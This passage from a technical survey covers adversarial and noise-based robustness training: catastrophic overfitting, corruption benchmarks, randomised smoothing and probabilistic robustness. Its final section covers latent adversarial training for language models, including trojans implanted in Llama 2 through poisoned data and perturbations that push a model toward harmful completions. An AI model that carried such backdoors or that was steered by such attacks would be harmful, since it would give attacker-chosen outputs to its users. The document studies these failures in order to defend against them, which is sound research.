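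In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) repeated FGSM training and saved the weights often enough to follow catastrophic overfitting within an epoch. Over 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under the training attack also rose, so anyone monitoring only that attack would see an improvement. A short PGD test can miss the collapse too, since accuracy measured with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%.

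There is some warning at this finer scale. In Pan's runs, the FGSM and PGD directions began to diverge 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) uses a signal that needs less computation, comparing the gradient that produced the perturbation with the gradient at the perturbed image, which the weight update computes anyway. In the paper's example, the similarity between these gradients started to drop about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

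Stopping training at the first sign that robustness is collapsing preserves some of it but lowers clean accuracy. When Wong and colleagues stopped FGSM training early, the network had 38.86% accuracy under PGD and only 71.14% on clean images. Robustness collapses earlier when the perturbation budget is larger. In experiments by He and colleagues, it collapsed at epoch 23 for $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and at epoch 10 for 16/255.

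Training does not repair the damage because the damage barely changes the training loss. Pan moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the path, while robust accuracy fell by between 69% and 77% of its value.

### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues attribute the benefit of a random start to more varied training examples. FGSM from the clean image moves every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$, so training covers only the corners of the set of allowed perturbations. A random start spreads the examples through the interior. A step of $2\varepsilon$ pushes every pixel back to the edge, which would explain why training with that step size collapsed despite the random start.

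Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD training example to a corner of the allowed perturbation set. The network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so ten-step PGD training works without examples from the interior. They also removed the random start from single-step training and shortened the step to 7/255. With early stopping, robust accuracy was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% with a random start and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step. The slightly shorter step did about as well as the random start, so the variety that random starts add cannot be essential.

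They chose 7/255 because they thought the random start helped by making perturbations smaller. For an image with $d$ pixel values, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 = d \left( -\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} \right).$$

At $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$ this gives a typical change of $0.89\varepsilon$ per pixel, or about 7/255 for a budget of 8/255. The error of FGSM's linear approximation grows with the square of the perturbation's length, so a shorter perturbation should be a more reliable attack.

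Their own results at other budgets don't quite fit the explanation that random starts help by making perturbations smaller. FGSM training worked up to 6/255 without a random start and up to 9/255 with one. At 9/255, the random-start perturbation has a typical size of 8/255, well above the 6/255 limit for plain FGSM, so smaller perturbations can account for only part of the improvement.

N-FGSM, by de Jorge and colleagues, is harder to explain this way. It draws noise from $[-2\varepsilon, 2\varepsilon]$, takes a gradient step of size $\varepsilon$ from the noisy image and does not clip the result, so a pixel can change by as much as $3\varepsilon$. The researchers treat the noise as data augmentation and apply the attack's budget around the noisy image instead of the original. Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020), in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, had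 already added uniform noise in this way, but only up to $\varepsilon$.

Clipping would defeat the purpose of the stronger noise because, on average, it would remove half of the gradient step's effect at this noise level. A pixel whose noise already exceeds $\varepsilon$ in the gradient's direction ends at $\varepsilon$ after clipping, with or without the step. De Jorge and colleagues found that clipping lowered robust accuracy, and lowered it more as they increased the noise.

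The next table compares typical (root-mean-square) pixel changes, assuming the noise is independent of the gradient's signs. The linear approximation is centered on the point where the gradient is computed, so the distance from that point matters as well as the distance from the clean image.

| Training perturbation | Change from the clean image | Distance from the gradient's starting point | Result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
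|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | $1.00\varepsilon$ | $1.00\varepsilon$ | Collapse |
| FGSM-RS, $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$ | $0.89\varepsilon$ | $0.95\varepsilon$ | Usually robust |
| FGSM-RS, $\alpha = 2\varepsilon$ | $1.00\varepsilon$ | $1.15\varepsilon$ | Collapse |
| N-FGSM | $1.53\varepsilon$ | $1.00\varepsilon$ | Robust |

N-FGSM makes the largest perturbations and doesn't collapse. It takes the same gradient step as FGSM, so the noise must do something other than shorten that step.

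A third explanation is that noise in training keeps the loss closer to linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion have the best evidence that linearity matters, because they controlled it directly. Their regulariser, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. FGSM training with GradAlign needed no random start and did not collapse at budgets up to 32/255 or over 200 epochs of training. Training with GradAlign takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training, because differentiating the penalty requires a second pass through the gradient computation.

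They also found a way that noise might have the same effect. In a one-layer network with four filters, collapse coincided with one filter turning into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Training on noisy images may discourage such filters, since they make the network's outputs erratic. In larger networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

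De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around images after training and found that the surface was smooth with N-FGSM, as with GradAlign, but distorted with FGSM and FGSM-RS. N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness with a third of the computation. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, arrived at a similar method by simplifying GradAlign step by step. They found that they could drop the alignment penalty and keep only the noise.

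Noise does not guarantee a nearly linear loss. De Jorge and colleagues saw FGSM-RS fail on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, although Wong and colleagues had reported success at that budget. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM-RS collapse after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, but they did not repeat the run. N-FGSM can also perform poorly. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, Teymourian and colleagues measured its accuracy under AutoAttack at 1.90%, compared with 35.54% for their own method, SORA.

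SORA keeps the uniform random start but adjusts the step size to the measured curvature of the loss. Teymourian and colleagues revive a form of the variety explanation, in which a network trained with one fixed step size learns to do well at that distance and fails at others. One of their collapsed networks was accurate under FGSM at 6/255 but not at 2/255. Their component tests on PathMNIST support adapting the step more than varying it. Removing the random variation in step size lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD only from 45.56% to 45.35%, whereas removing the adaptation lowered it to 17.23%.

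Linearity is the best supported of the three explanations, but it partly restates the problem, since a single gradient step fails exactly when the loss is far from linear. It does not explain why some networks become nonlinear during training and others with the same settings do not.

### Noise in the best current methods

Many fast methods now differ mainly in where the gradient step starts and which penalty they add. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than twenty of them with the same architecture, schedule and data. The table shows a selection at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, with standard deviations over three runs. It also includes Pan's later method, with standard deviations over four runs. Training times are for CIFAR-10.

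| Method | Start of the gradient step | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Clean image | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 16.62% ± 0.54 | 33 |
| FGSM-RS | Uniform noise up to $\varepsilon$ | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 21.42% ± 2.24 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | Stronger uniform noise, no clipping | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 24.86% ± 0.46 | 32 |
| FGSM-PGI | Perturbations from earlier in training | 49.89% ± 0.08 | 26.29% ± 0.16 | 44 |
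| NuAT | Random signs, $\pm 0.5\varepsilon$ | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 14.41% ± 3.29 | 49 |
| Pan | Random signs, $\pm 0.5\varepsilon$ | 50.45% ± 0.20 | 27.15% ± 0.04 | 63 |
| PGD with averaged weights | – | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 26.90% ± 0.17 | 117 |

The benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best on held-out images, which is why FGSM scores 37% instead of zero. FGSM-RS takes no longer than FGSM and is almost six points more robust on average, but its results vary widely between runs. N-FGSM is better and varies much less between runs, with the same amount of computation.

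Among the strongest methods, NuAT and Pan's method add a penalty on differences between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed versions of a batch. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced FGSM-PGI, which starts from previously saved perturbations instead of fresh noise. FGSM-PGI comes within 0.6 points of Pan's method on CIFAR-10, so a good start doesn't have to be random. However, storing the perturbations takes memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 GB, compared with 4.6 GB for N-FGSM. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a method that avoids noise altogether by changing the norm.

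Pan's method has the highest AutoAttack accuracy of any fast method in the comparison on all three datasets, and it still draws a random start for every batch. The random start alone doesn't keep training stable, and two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without a further safeguard. The safeguard checks PGD accuracy on held-out images after each epoch and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best. None of the four runs with the safeguard collapsed, but it acted in only one of them, so the evidence for it is limited. The method's lead over NuAT on CIFAR-10 is also small, at 0.35 points.

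Pan's method has a similar start to the randomised step of Tramèr and colleagues, which failed in 2017. If $\alpha$ is half the budget, their method also begins by shifting each pixel by $\pm 0.5\varepsilon$ at random, but then moves it only $0.5\varepsilon$ along the gradient, so about half the pixels return to their original values. Pan's step is twice as long, so every pixel ends up at least $0.5\varepsilon$ from its original value in the gradient's direction.

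## Image corruptions and average-case robustness: where noise competes

Blur, snow and heavy compression also make classifiers fail, although nobody chooses them to cause errors. Robustness to these corruptions means average accuracy over the ones that occur. Training on random noise can compete with adversarial training by this measure, and published comparisons differ on which is better.

### The corruption benchmarks

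Hendrycks and Dietterich published the standard tests, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, in 2019. Each applies 15 corruptions to ordinary test images, at five levels of severity:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- **Blur:** defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- **Digital:** changes in contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

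The usual score is the average accuracy over all 75 combinations. The benchmarks are supposed to contain only corruptions absent from training, so a network trained on noise has an advantage on a fifth of the test.

Image corruptions can be much larger than adversarial perturbations. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) measured the average $L_2$ length of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. It ranged from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the strongest change in brightness, while the usual $L_2$ attack budget is 0.5.

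The published ImageNet-C images were JPEG-compressed after they were corrupted. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that this compression greatly affects measured accuracy. Their noise-trained network had 57% accuracy under the strongest Gaussian noise when they added the noise themselves, but 10% on the published files.

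### Three studies with different winners

On CIFAR-10-C, Ford and colleagues compared the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues with networks of a similar wide design trained on Gaussian noise. For each training image, they drew the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$ uniformly between zero and a maximum. With a maximum of 0.1, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, noise training gave 81.2% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for adversarial training. Adversarial training was more accurate on every type of blur.

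Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found a much clearer advantage for noise on ImageNet-C. They further trained a ResNet-50 that had already been trained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half of each batch. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, and its clean accuracy hardly changed. A released ResNet-50 with adversarial training scored 29.1%, ten points below the normally trained model.

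Kireev and colleagues found the opposite ranking on CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-18. Adversarial training with an $L_2$ budget of only 0.1 scored 83.4%, against 80.5% for training with Gaussian noise on every image. But training with noise on half of the images scored 85.0%, so adversarial training beat noise training only when every training image had noise.

The last column of the table leaves out the noise corruptions. For CIFAR-10-C, it averages the published results for the other 12 corruptions.

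| Test and network | Training | All corruptions | Without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, wide ResNet | Normal | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| | PGD, $L_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 80.9% | 81.8% |
| | Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 | Normal | 74.6% | 80.1% |
| | One step, $L_2$ budget 0.1 | 83.4% | 83.8% |
| | Gaussian noise on every image | 80.5% | 79.4% |
| | Gaussian noise on half the images | 85.0% | 83.9% |
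| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | Normal | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| | Adversarial | 29.1% | 32.0% |
| | Gaussian noise on half the images | 49.4% | 47.1% |

### What accounts for the disagreement

The result of the first comparison depends on the noise corruptions. Ford and colleagues left Gaussian noise out of their average but kept shot, impulse and speckle noise, on which the noise-trained network did very well. On everything else it did slightly worse than a normally trained network. The same is true of the ResNet-18 trained with noise on every image.

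Adding noise to half the images works better than adding it to all of them because of what Kireev and colleagues call $\sigma$-overfitting. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise of a fixed $\sigma$ has nearly the same length every time, about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ pixel values. With $\sigma = 0.05$ on CIFAR-10, the length is about 2.77. A network trained only on such images comes to perform well at that distance from a clean image, but its training loss doesn't control its behavior at smaller distances. Its loss was lowest at almost exactly the noise level used in training and higher with less noise. Mixing in clean images largely fixes this. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, noise on every image scored 46.7%, slightly below normal training at 47.5%, while noise on half the images scored 55.2%.

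The amount of noise matters too. Raising the maximum $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the CIFAR-10-C accuracy of Ford and colleagues' network to 74.7%, below that of a normally trained network. Rusak and colleagues got their best ImageNet-C result with a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5, which is very strong noise. Drawing $\sigma$ from several smaller values gave almost the same overall score, but the score was 1.9 points lower when the noise corruptions were excluded.

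The results of adversarial training depend just as much on its budget. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, an $L_\infty$ budget of 1/255 gave 82.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, while the usual 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly worse than no adversarial training. Under $L_2$, accuracy fell from 83.4% with a budget of 0.1 to 79.4% with 0.5 and 73.7% with 1. They attribute the decline to the loss of clean accuracy, which eventually outweighs the gain in robustness. This loss probably also explains the poor ImageNet-C result, since the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had only 60.5% clean accuracy, compared with about 75% for the normal one. But budget alone doesn't determine the result, because Mądry and colleagues' network was also trained at 8/255 and improved on normal training by 4.6 points. The two studies used different architectures and training settings.

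When both are well tuned, noise training and adversarial training tie at about 84% accuracy on the CIFAR-10-C corruptions other than noise. Noise training looks stronger on ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues gained 4.8 points there with it, excluding noise corruptions, whereas small-budget adversarial training gained only 0.9 points on ImageNet-100 with noise corruptions included. These figures come from different networks and tests, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

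Adversarial training and Gaussian noise both reduce accuracy on fog and low contrast, sometimes badly. At the strongest contrast change on CIFAR-10-C, Ford and colleagues measured 85.7% accuracy for normal training, 55.3% for adversarial training and 19.4% for Gaussian noise with $\sigma$ up to 0.1. The gains also seem specific to synthetic corruptions. On paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, Kireev and colleagues' networks scored 33.2% after either normal or $L_2$ adversarial training, and 32.6% after training with noise on half the images.

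It is still surprising that a budget of 0.1 helps against changes ten or a hundred times as long. The small-budget formula, in which adversarial training penalises the input gradient, does not fully explain this, since an explicit gradient penalty reached only 78.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Kireev and colleagues suggest that moving the nearest error further away also does so for errors in typical directions.

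They also tried perturbing the network's internal activations along with the image, in a single gradient step. The idea comes from a measure of visual similarity that compares two images by the activations they produce in a network. The method raised CIFAR-10-C accuracy to 84.1% and combined well with other methods. Adding it to the strongest version of AugMix, which trains on mixtures of randomly altered images, raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.6%. AugMix uses no gradient search, and it was already more accurate than either noise or adversarial training alone.

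### Noise that a network learns to make worse

Rusak and colleagues also tested perturbations between random and adversarial, drawn at random from an adversarially trained noise distribution. They trained a small generator network to turn Gaussian noise into the noise distribution that most raises the classifier's loss on the correct label. The generator does not take the image as input, and it processes each pixel separately, so it cannot produce spatial patterns. Its output has a fixed $L_2$ length.

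To measure how harmful the noise was, they drew one noise vector per image and lengthened it until the classifier failed. For a normal ResNet-50, the median length at failure was 39.0 for Gaussian noise, 39.1 for uniform noise and 16.2 for the learned noise. Learning the distribution therefore more than halved the noise needed, even though the noise was drawn without knowledge of the image.

Training then alternates between the classifier and the generator. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from earlier versions so that the classifier stays robust to that noise too. The researchers also periodically restart the generator from scratch, because it can get stuck on one kind of noise.

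| Training | Gaussian noise tolerated | Learned noise tolerated | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 39.0 | 15.7 | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.8 | 31.8 | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise | 136.7 | 95.4 | 51.1% | 47.7% |

Training with the learned noise made the classifier far more tolerant of noise, including Gaussian noise. Little of this gain carried over to other corruptions, where the learned noise beat plain Gaussian noise in training by 0.6 points. Well-tuned Gaussian noise provided most of the benefit on those corruptions. A second generator, which could correlate neighbouring pixels, helped with snow but scored 47.0% overall when the noise corruptions were excluded.

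Both kinds of noise training also helped a little against gradient attacks. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.001, about a thirtieth of 8/255, accuracy was 18.1% with normal training, 28.1% with Gaussian noise, 28.6% with learned noise and 58.5% with adversarial training.

### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Ford and colleagues explain why average-case and worst-case robustness are connected at all. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ causes an error with probability $\mu$. Only the noise's component perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that component is itself Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The distance to the nearest error is therefore

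$$d = -\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. On CIFAR-10 the noise itself has a length of about 5.5.

The formula also shows why lowering the error rate in noise improves robustness slowly. Reducing the rate from 5% to 0.1% increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.16 to 0.31. The rate would have to fall below about three in ten million for that distance to exceed the usual $L_2$ budget of 0.5.

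Real networks have curved boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that most test images on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lay close to the predicted relationship. In one example, adding noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ to a photograph of a panda made an ImageNet network classify it as "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. The relationship then predicts that the nearest image classified as a miniature poodle is at a distance of 0.246. A targeted PGD search found one at 0.189. An untargeted search found a different error, "indri", at 0.024, so the error rate for one class can be a poor guide to the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

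For noisy images, one direction of the relationship between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error holds for any decision boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if the error rate in noise is $\mu < 1/2$, at least half of the noisy images lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. For a given error rate, the median distance to an error is largest when the boundary is flat. A classifier that makes errors in noise must therefore have adversarial examples close to most noisy images.

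Robustness near clean images does not guarantee accuracy in noise, however. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resists small perturbations but was 78.2% accurate under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$, compared with 96.9% for a standard network. The robust network appears to round pixel values towards black or white, which removes small changes and makes its decision boundary far from flat. On natural images, robustness and accuracy in noise are linked reliably enough that Ford and colleagues recommend noise as a low-compute check for gradient masking. They tested several ImageNet defences that had only made gradients uninformative, and none improved accuracy in noise.

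### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a way to turn robustness to random noise into a guarantee against every small $L_2$ perturbation. At prediction time, the method's "smoothed classifier" adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer.

Suppose a class wins with probability $p > 1/2$. An attacker who shifts the image by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and most of the shifted cloud overlaps the old one. For a given $p$, the region of inputs that loses most probability from the shift is a half-space facing away from $\delta$. Even in that case, the class keeps a probability of

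$$\Phi\left( \Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma} \right).$$

This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so no perturbation that short can change the vote. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the guaranteed radius is 0.58. The radius has the same formula as Ford and colleagues' distance, but here the flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for any network.

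Training with noise is necessary because $p$ is high only if the network can classify noisy images. On the Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, Kireev and colleagues' normally trained network was 47.1% accurate, while their network trained with noise on half its images was 90.8% accurate. Training with noise provides no guarantee by itself, because the proof applies to the vote and not to any single prediction.

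The vote requires many passes through the network for each image, and the method can only estimate $p$ by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, $p$ is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$. More noise extends that limit but makes images harder to recognise. The guarantee is also weak for $L_\infty$ attacks. Changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of 1.74, and guaranteeing robustness to it with $\sigma = 0.5$ would require $p$ above 0.9997.

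Adversarial training improves the smoothed classifier further. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), Salman and colleagues used gradients to search for perturbations that damage the average prediction over several noisy copies of an image, then trained on the perturbed images with noise added. The guarantee still comes from the random noise, but adversarial training raised the share of ImageNet images guaranteed a correct answer within an $L_2$ radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56%.

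### Surviving most perturbations

Many uses need no guarantee against every perturbation, only high probabilistic robustness. For a single image $x$ with correct class $y$, this is

$$\mathrm{PR}(x) = \Pr_\delta\left[ f(x + \delta) = y \right],$$

where $\delta$ is a random perturbation and $f$ gives the class the model predicts. A test can average this over images or count the images for which it is at least $1 - \rho$, with a tolerance $\rho$ such as 1%.

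Robey and colleagues show in theory that tolerating a few failures can greatly reduce the error that robustness adds. For two Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions, the added error of the best linear classifier under an $L_2$ budget shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ for any fixed tolerance above zero, but does not shrink if no failure is allowed.

Their training method, which trains on the most damaging of several random draws, minimises the average of the worst fraction $\rho$ of losses. Finance calls this quantity the conditional value at risk. For losses $\ell(\delta)$ it equals

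$$\min_{\alpha} \left\{ \alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\, \mathbb{E}_\delta \left[ \max(\ell(\delta) - \alpha, 0) \right] \right\}.$$

The best $\alpha$ is the threshold that only a fraction $\rho$ of the losses exceed. The algorithm adjusts $\alpha$ in a few steps and updates the weights using only the draws whose loss is above it. With $\rho = 1$ this is ordinary noise training, and a smaller $\rho$ puts more weight on rare failures. The algorithm searches over one number, $\alpha$, instead of thousands of pixels, and this search is convex.

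For 88.6% of CIFAR-10 test images, their network was correct on at least 99% of draws of uniform noise up to 8/255. The figure was 82.3% for PGD training and 79.2% for both noise training and normal training.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods and reached the opposite conclusion from Robey and colleagues, finding that adversarial training generally gives better probabilistic robustness than methods designed to improve it. PRBench scores only the images that a model classifies correctly without noise, so the lower clean accuracy of adversarial training doesn't affect its score, whereas Robey and colleagues count every test image. Dividing Robey and colleagues' figures by clean accuracy reverses their ranking, giving 97.6% for PGD training and 94.4% for their method.

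The table gives PRBench results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise up to 0.03 and a tolerance of 1%. Multiplying the published score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly and stably.

| Training | Clean | Stable, of correct images | Correct and stable, of all images | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 3 |
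| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Most damaging random draws | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 0.0% | 61 |
| PGD, true label | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 46.3% | 30 |
| PGD, label-free search | 87.6% | 98.1% | 85.9% | 44.8% | 27 |

Plain noise training gets the most images right under this noise, by 3.5 points, and takes no longer than normal training. The number of correct answers is the relevant measure for someone who only wants accuracy on slightly noisy images. The published score is more useful for judging whether a correct answer will reliably stay the same.

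The ranking changes when the test noise is stronger than the training noise. Under uniform test noise up to 0.12, the uniform-noise network classified about 66% of all images correctly and the PGD-trained network about 80%. A network trained on Gaussian noise also reached about 80%, so training on noise can match PGD training here if the noise is well chosen.

Robey and colleagues' method does worse than plain noise in PRBench, but plain noise achieved almost nothing in their own tests. Implementation probably matters a lot. The PRBench version of their method had 89.9% clean accuracy, compared with 93.8% in the original paper. This version was 33.5% accurate under 20-step PGD and 0% accurate under a stronger attack.

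### Weighting adversarial examples by their loss

Probabilistic adversarial training (PAT), which Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, tries to improve the average case with a gradient search. It draws perturbed images $x'$ from the distribution

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x') \propto \exp\left( -c_1 \|x' - x\|_2^2 \right) \exp\left( c_2 L(\theta, x', y) \right),$$

which favours images that are close to the original and have a high loss on the true label. The sampler alternates between adding Gaussian noise and taking a gradient step towards such images.

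PAT then gives each perturbed image a weight proportional to $\exp(-\beta L)$ in the training loss, so the most damaging examples count less. In theory, $\beta$ should equal $c_2$, so that the weight exactly cancels the second factor of the distribution and leaves only the Gaussian one. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with many perturbations of each image, the weighted gradient approaches the average gradient under that Gaussian, which is the gradient of ordinary noise training.

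The practical version instead draws one perturbation per image and compares weights across a batch, where a large $\beta$ would make training ignore all but the easiest images. The paper suggests a small value, such as 0.001. An example with a loss of 10 then gets only 1% less weight than an example with a loss of zero, so the method is close to ordinary adversarial training with a different sampler.

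PAT is more robust than PGD training at high noise levels but less accurate under attack. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, probabilistic robustness at noise level 0.1 was 95.5% for PAT and 95.3% for PGD training. At noise level 0.2, it was 80.6% for PAT and 77.0% for PGD training. Under PGD attack, PAT's accuracy was 32.5%, more than 13 points below that of PGD training. On CIFAR-100 with a wide network, PAT led PGD training by 8.1 points at noise level 0.2, but MART was within 0.6 points of PAT.

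In the ablation, removing the weights lowered probabilistic robustness at level 0.2 by 0.8 to 3.1 points on three networks and made no difference on the fourth. If $\beta$ was near 0.001, the weights were probably too weak to cause this drop, and variation between training runs may explain much of it. One FGSM-trained network went from 0% to 42.6% accuracy under PGD with the weights added, while three others stayed at or near zero. That looks more like a run that happened to avoid catastrophic overfitting than an effect of the weights.

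The main comparison includes normal training and seven adversarial methods besides PAT, but no network trained on plain noise. PAT would become Gaussian noise training if its weights were exact, so Gaussian noise training is the most important baseline to add. The PRBench results suggest it would be a strong baseline, with much higher clean accuracy and no gradient search.

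## Perturbing the embeddings and activations of language models

A gradient attack on an image adds a small number to each pixel. The same attack doesn't work directly on text, because a language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and adding a small $\delta$ to a token doesn't produce another token. Researchers who train language models on perturbations therefore usually add them to the numbers that the model computes from the text.

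### Embeddings, activations and completions

A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2). Each layer then adds to that list, and the running total is called the residual stream. Adversarial training can perturb either the embeddings or the residual stream at a later layer, which is called a latent perturbation. The loss has a gradient with respect to both, so PGD works much as it does on images.

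Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, argue for perturbing later layers because these represent the input more abstractly, so a short step there may set off a failure that would otherwise need a rare and hard-to-find prompt. The search has more freedom than an actual attacker because it can reach activations that no real text produces. The researchers do not expect anyone to attack the activations directly. They aim to make the model robust to failures that its developers have not thought of.

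The label changes too. For an image classifier it is a single class, but for a language model it is a whole completion, the text that should follow the prompt. Let $f(x)$ be the activations at the perturbed layer, $g$ the rest of the model, $y$ the desired completion and $\tilde{y}$ an unwanted one. Untargeted latent adversarial training searches for

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(g(f(x) + \delta), y),$$

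which moves the model away from the desired completion. Targeted latent adversarial training searches for

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(g(f(x) + \delta), \tilde{y}),$$

which moves it towards the unwanted one. If $y$ is a refusal to explain how to build a bomb, $\tilde{y}$ might be the explanation. The untargeted search needs only examples of good behaviour, but it may succeed by making the model produce nonsense. The targeted search needs examples of the bad behaviour as well.

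### Latent, embedding and random perturbations compared

Casper and colleagues compared untargeted latent training with ordinary adversarial training, which perturbed image pixels and text embeddings. They also trained networks on random latent perturbations with the same norm as the adversarial ones, a control that few language-model studies include.

They first fine-tuned each network on poisoned data to implant trojans, which are hidden triggers, such as a keyword or an image patch, that produce a response chosen in advance. They then fine-tuned the networks on clean data with each kind of perturbation. They measured ordinary performance, the effect of the trojans, and either resistance to new kinds of attack or, for text generation, how far the model had forgotten undesirable text.

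Training for longer or with a larger budget changes the balance between ordinary and robust performance, so the researchers saved many versions of each network and looked at the Pareto frontier, the set of versions that no other version beats on both measures.

| Task and network | New attacks or undesirable text | Trojans |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Latent training fills the frontier | Latent training fills the frontier |
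| Detecting descriptions of injury, DeBERTa-v3-large | Latent training is best where the two measures are balanced | Latent training is best where the two measures are balanced |
| Text generation, Llama 2 7B, Anthropic data | Little difference | Latent beats embedding training |
| Text generation, Llama 2 7B, BeaverTails data | Latent beats embedding training | Embedding beats latent training |

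On ImageNet, latent training improved the area under the frontier by 68% more than pixel training did, both for 18 unfamiliar attacks and for patch trojans. For trojans triggered by natural image features, the advantage was only 1.5%. In text classification, the advantage was 1.1% for attacks written by people and 1.0% for trojans. The two text-generation experiments used the same trojans and gave opposite results, so which method does better evidently depends on the fine-tuning data.

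The frontier may also make latent training look better than it is, because it shows only the best versions a method can produce. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept one that gave good clean and robust performance, whereas pixel and embedding training involve no choice of layer. They acknowledge that latent training is less predictable and takes more effort to configure.

Random latent perturbations never gave the best trade-off on ImageNet. The perturbations compared had equal norms, so this is a fair test of whether direction matters. It doesn't show how well random noise can do, because noise with a larger norm might have worked better.

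In text generation, all three methods sometimes entrenched a trojan. With certain perturbation budgets and stopping times, fine-tuning on clean data made Llama 2 more likely to give the trojan's response, even though the data never contained the trigger. Random perturbations also had this effect, so the adversarial search cannot be the only cause. Fine-tuning without perturbations could show whether the perturbations contributed at all, but the comparison does not include it.

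### Steering the model towards a known failure

Developers often know roughly what they want a model to stop doing. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this knowledge to choose the target. The method requires two datasets. One pairs each harmful request $x$ with a harmless completion $c$, usually a refusal, and a harmful completion $r$. The other contains benign requests, to keep the model useful.

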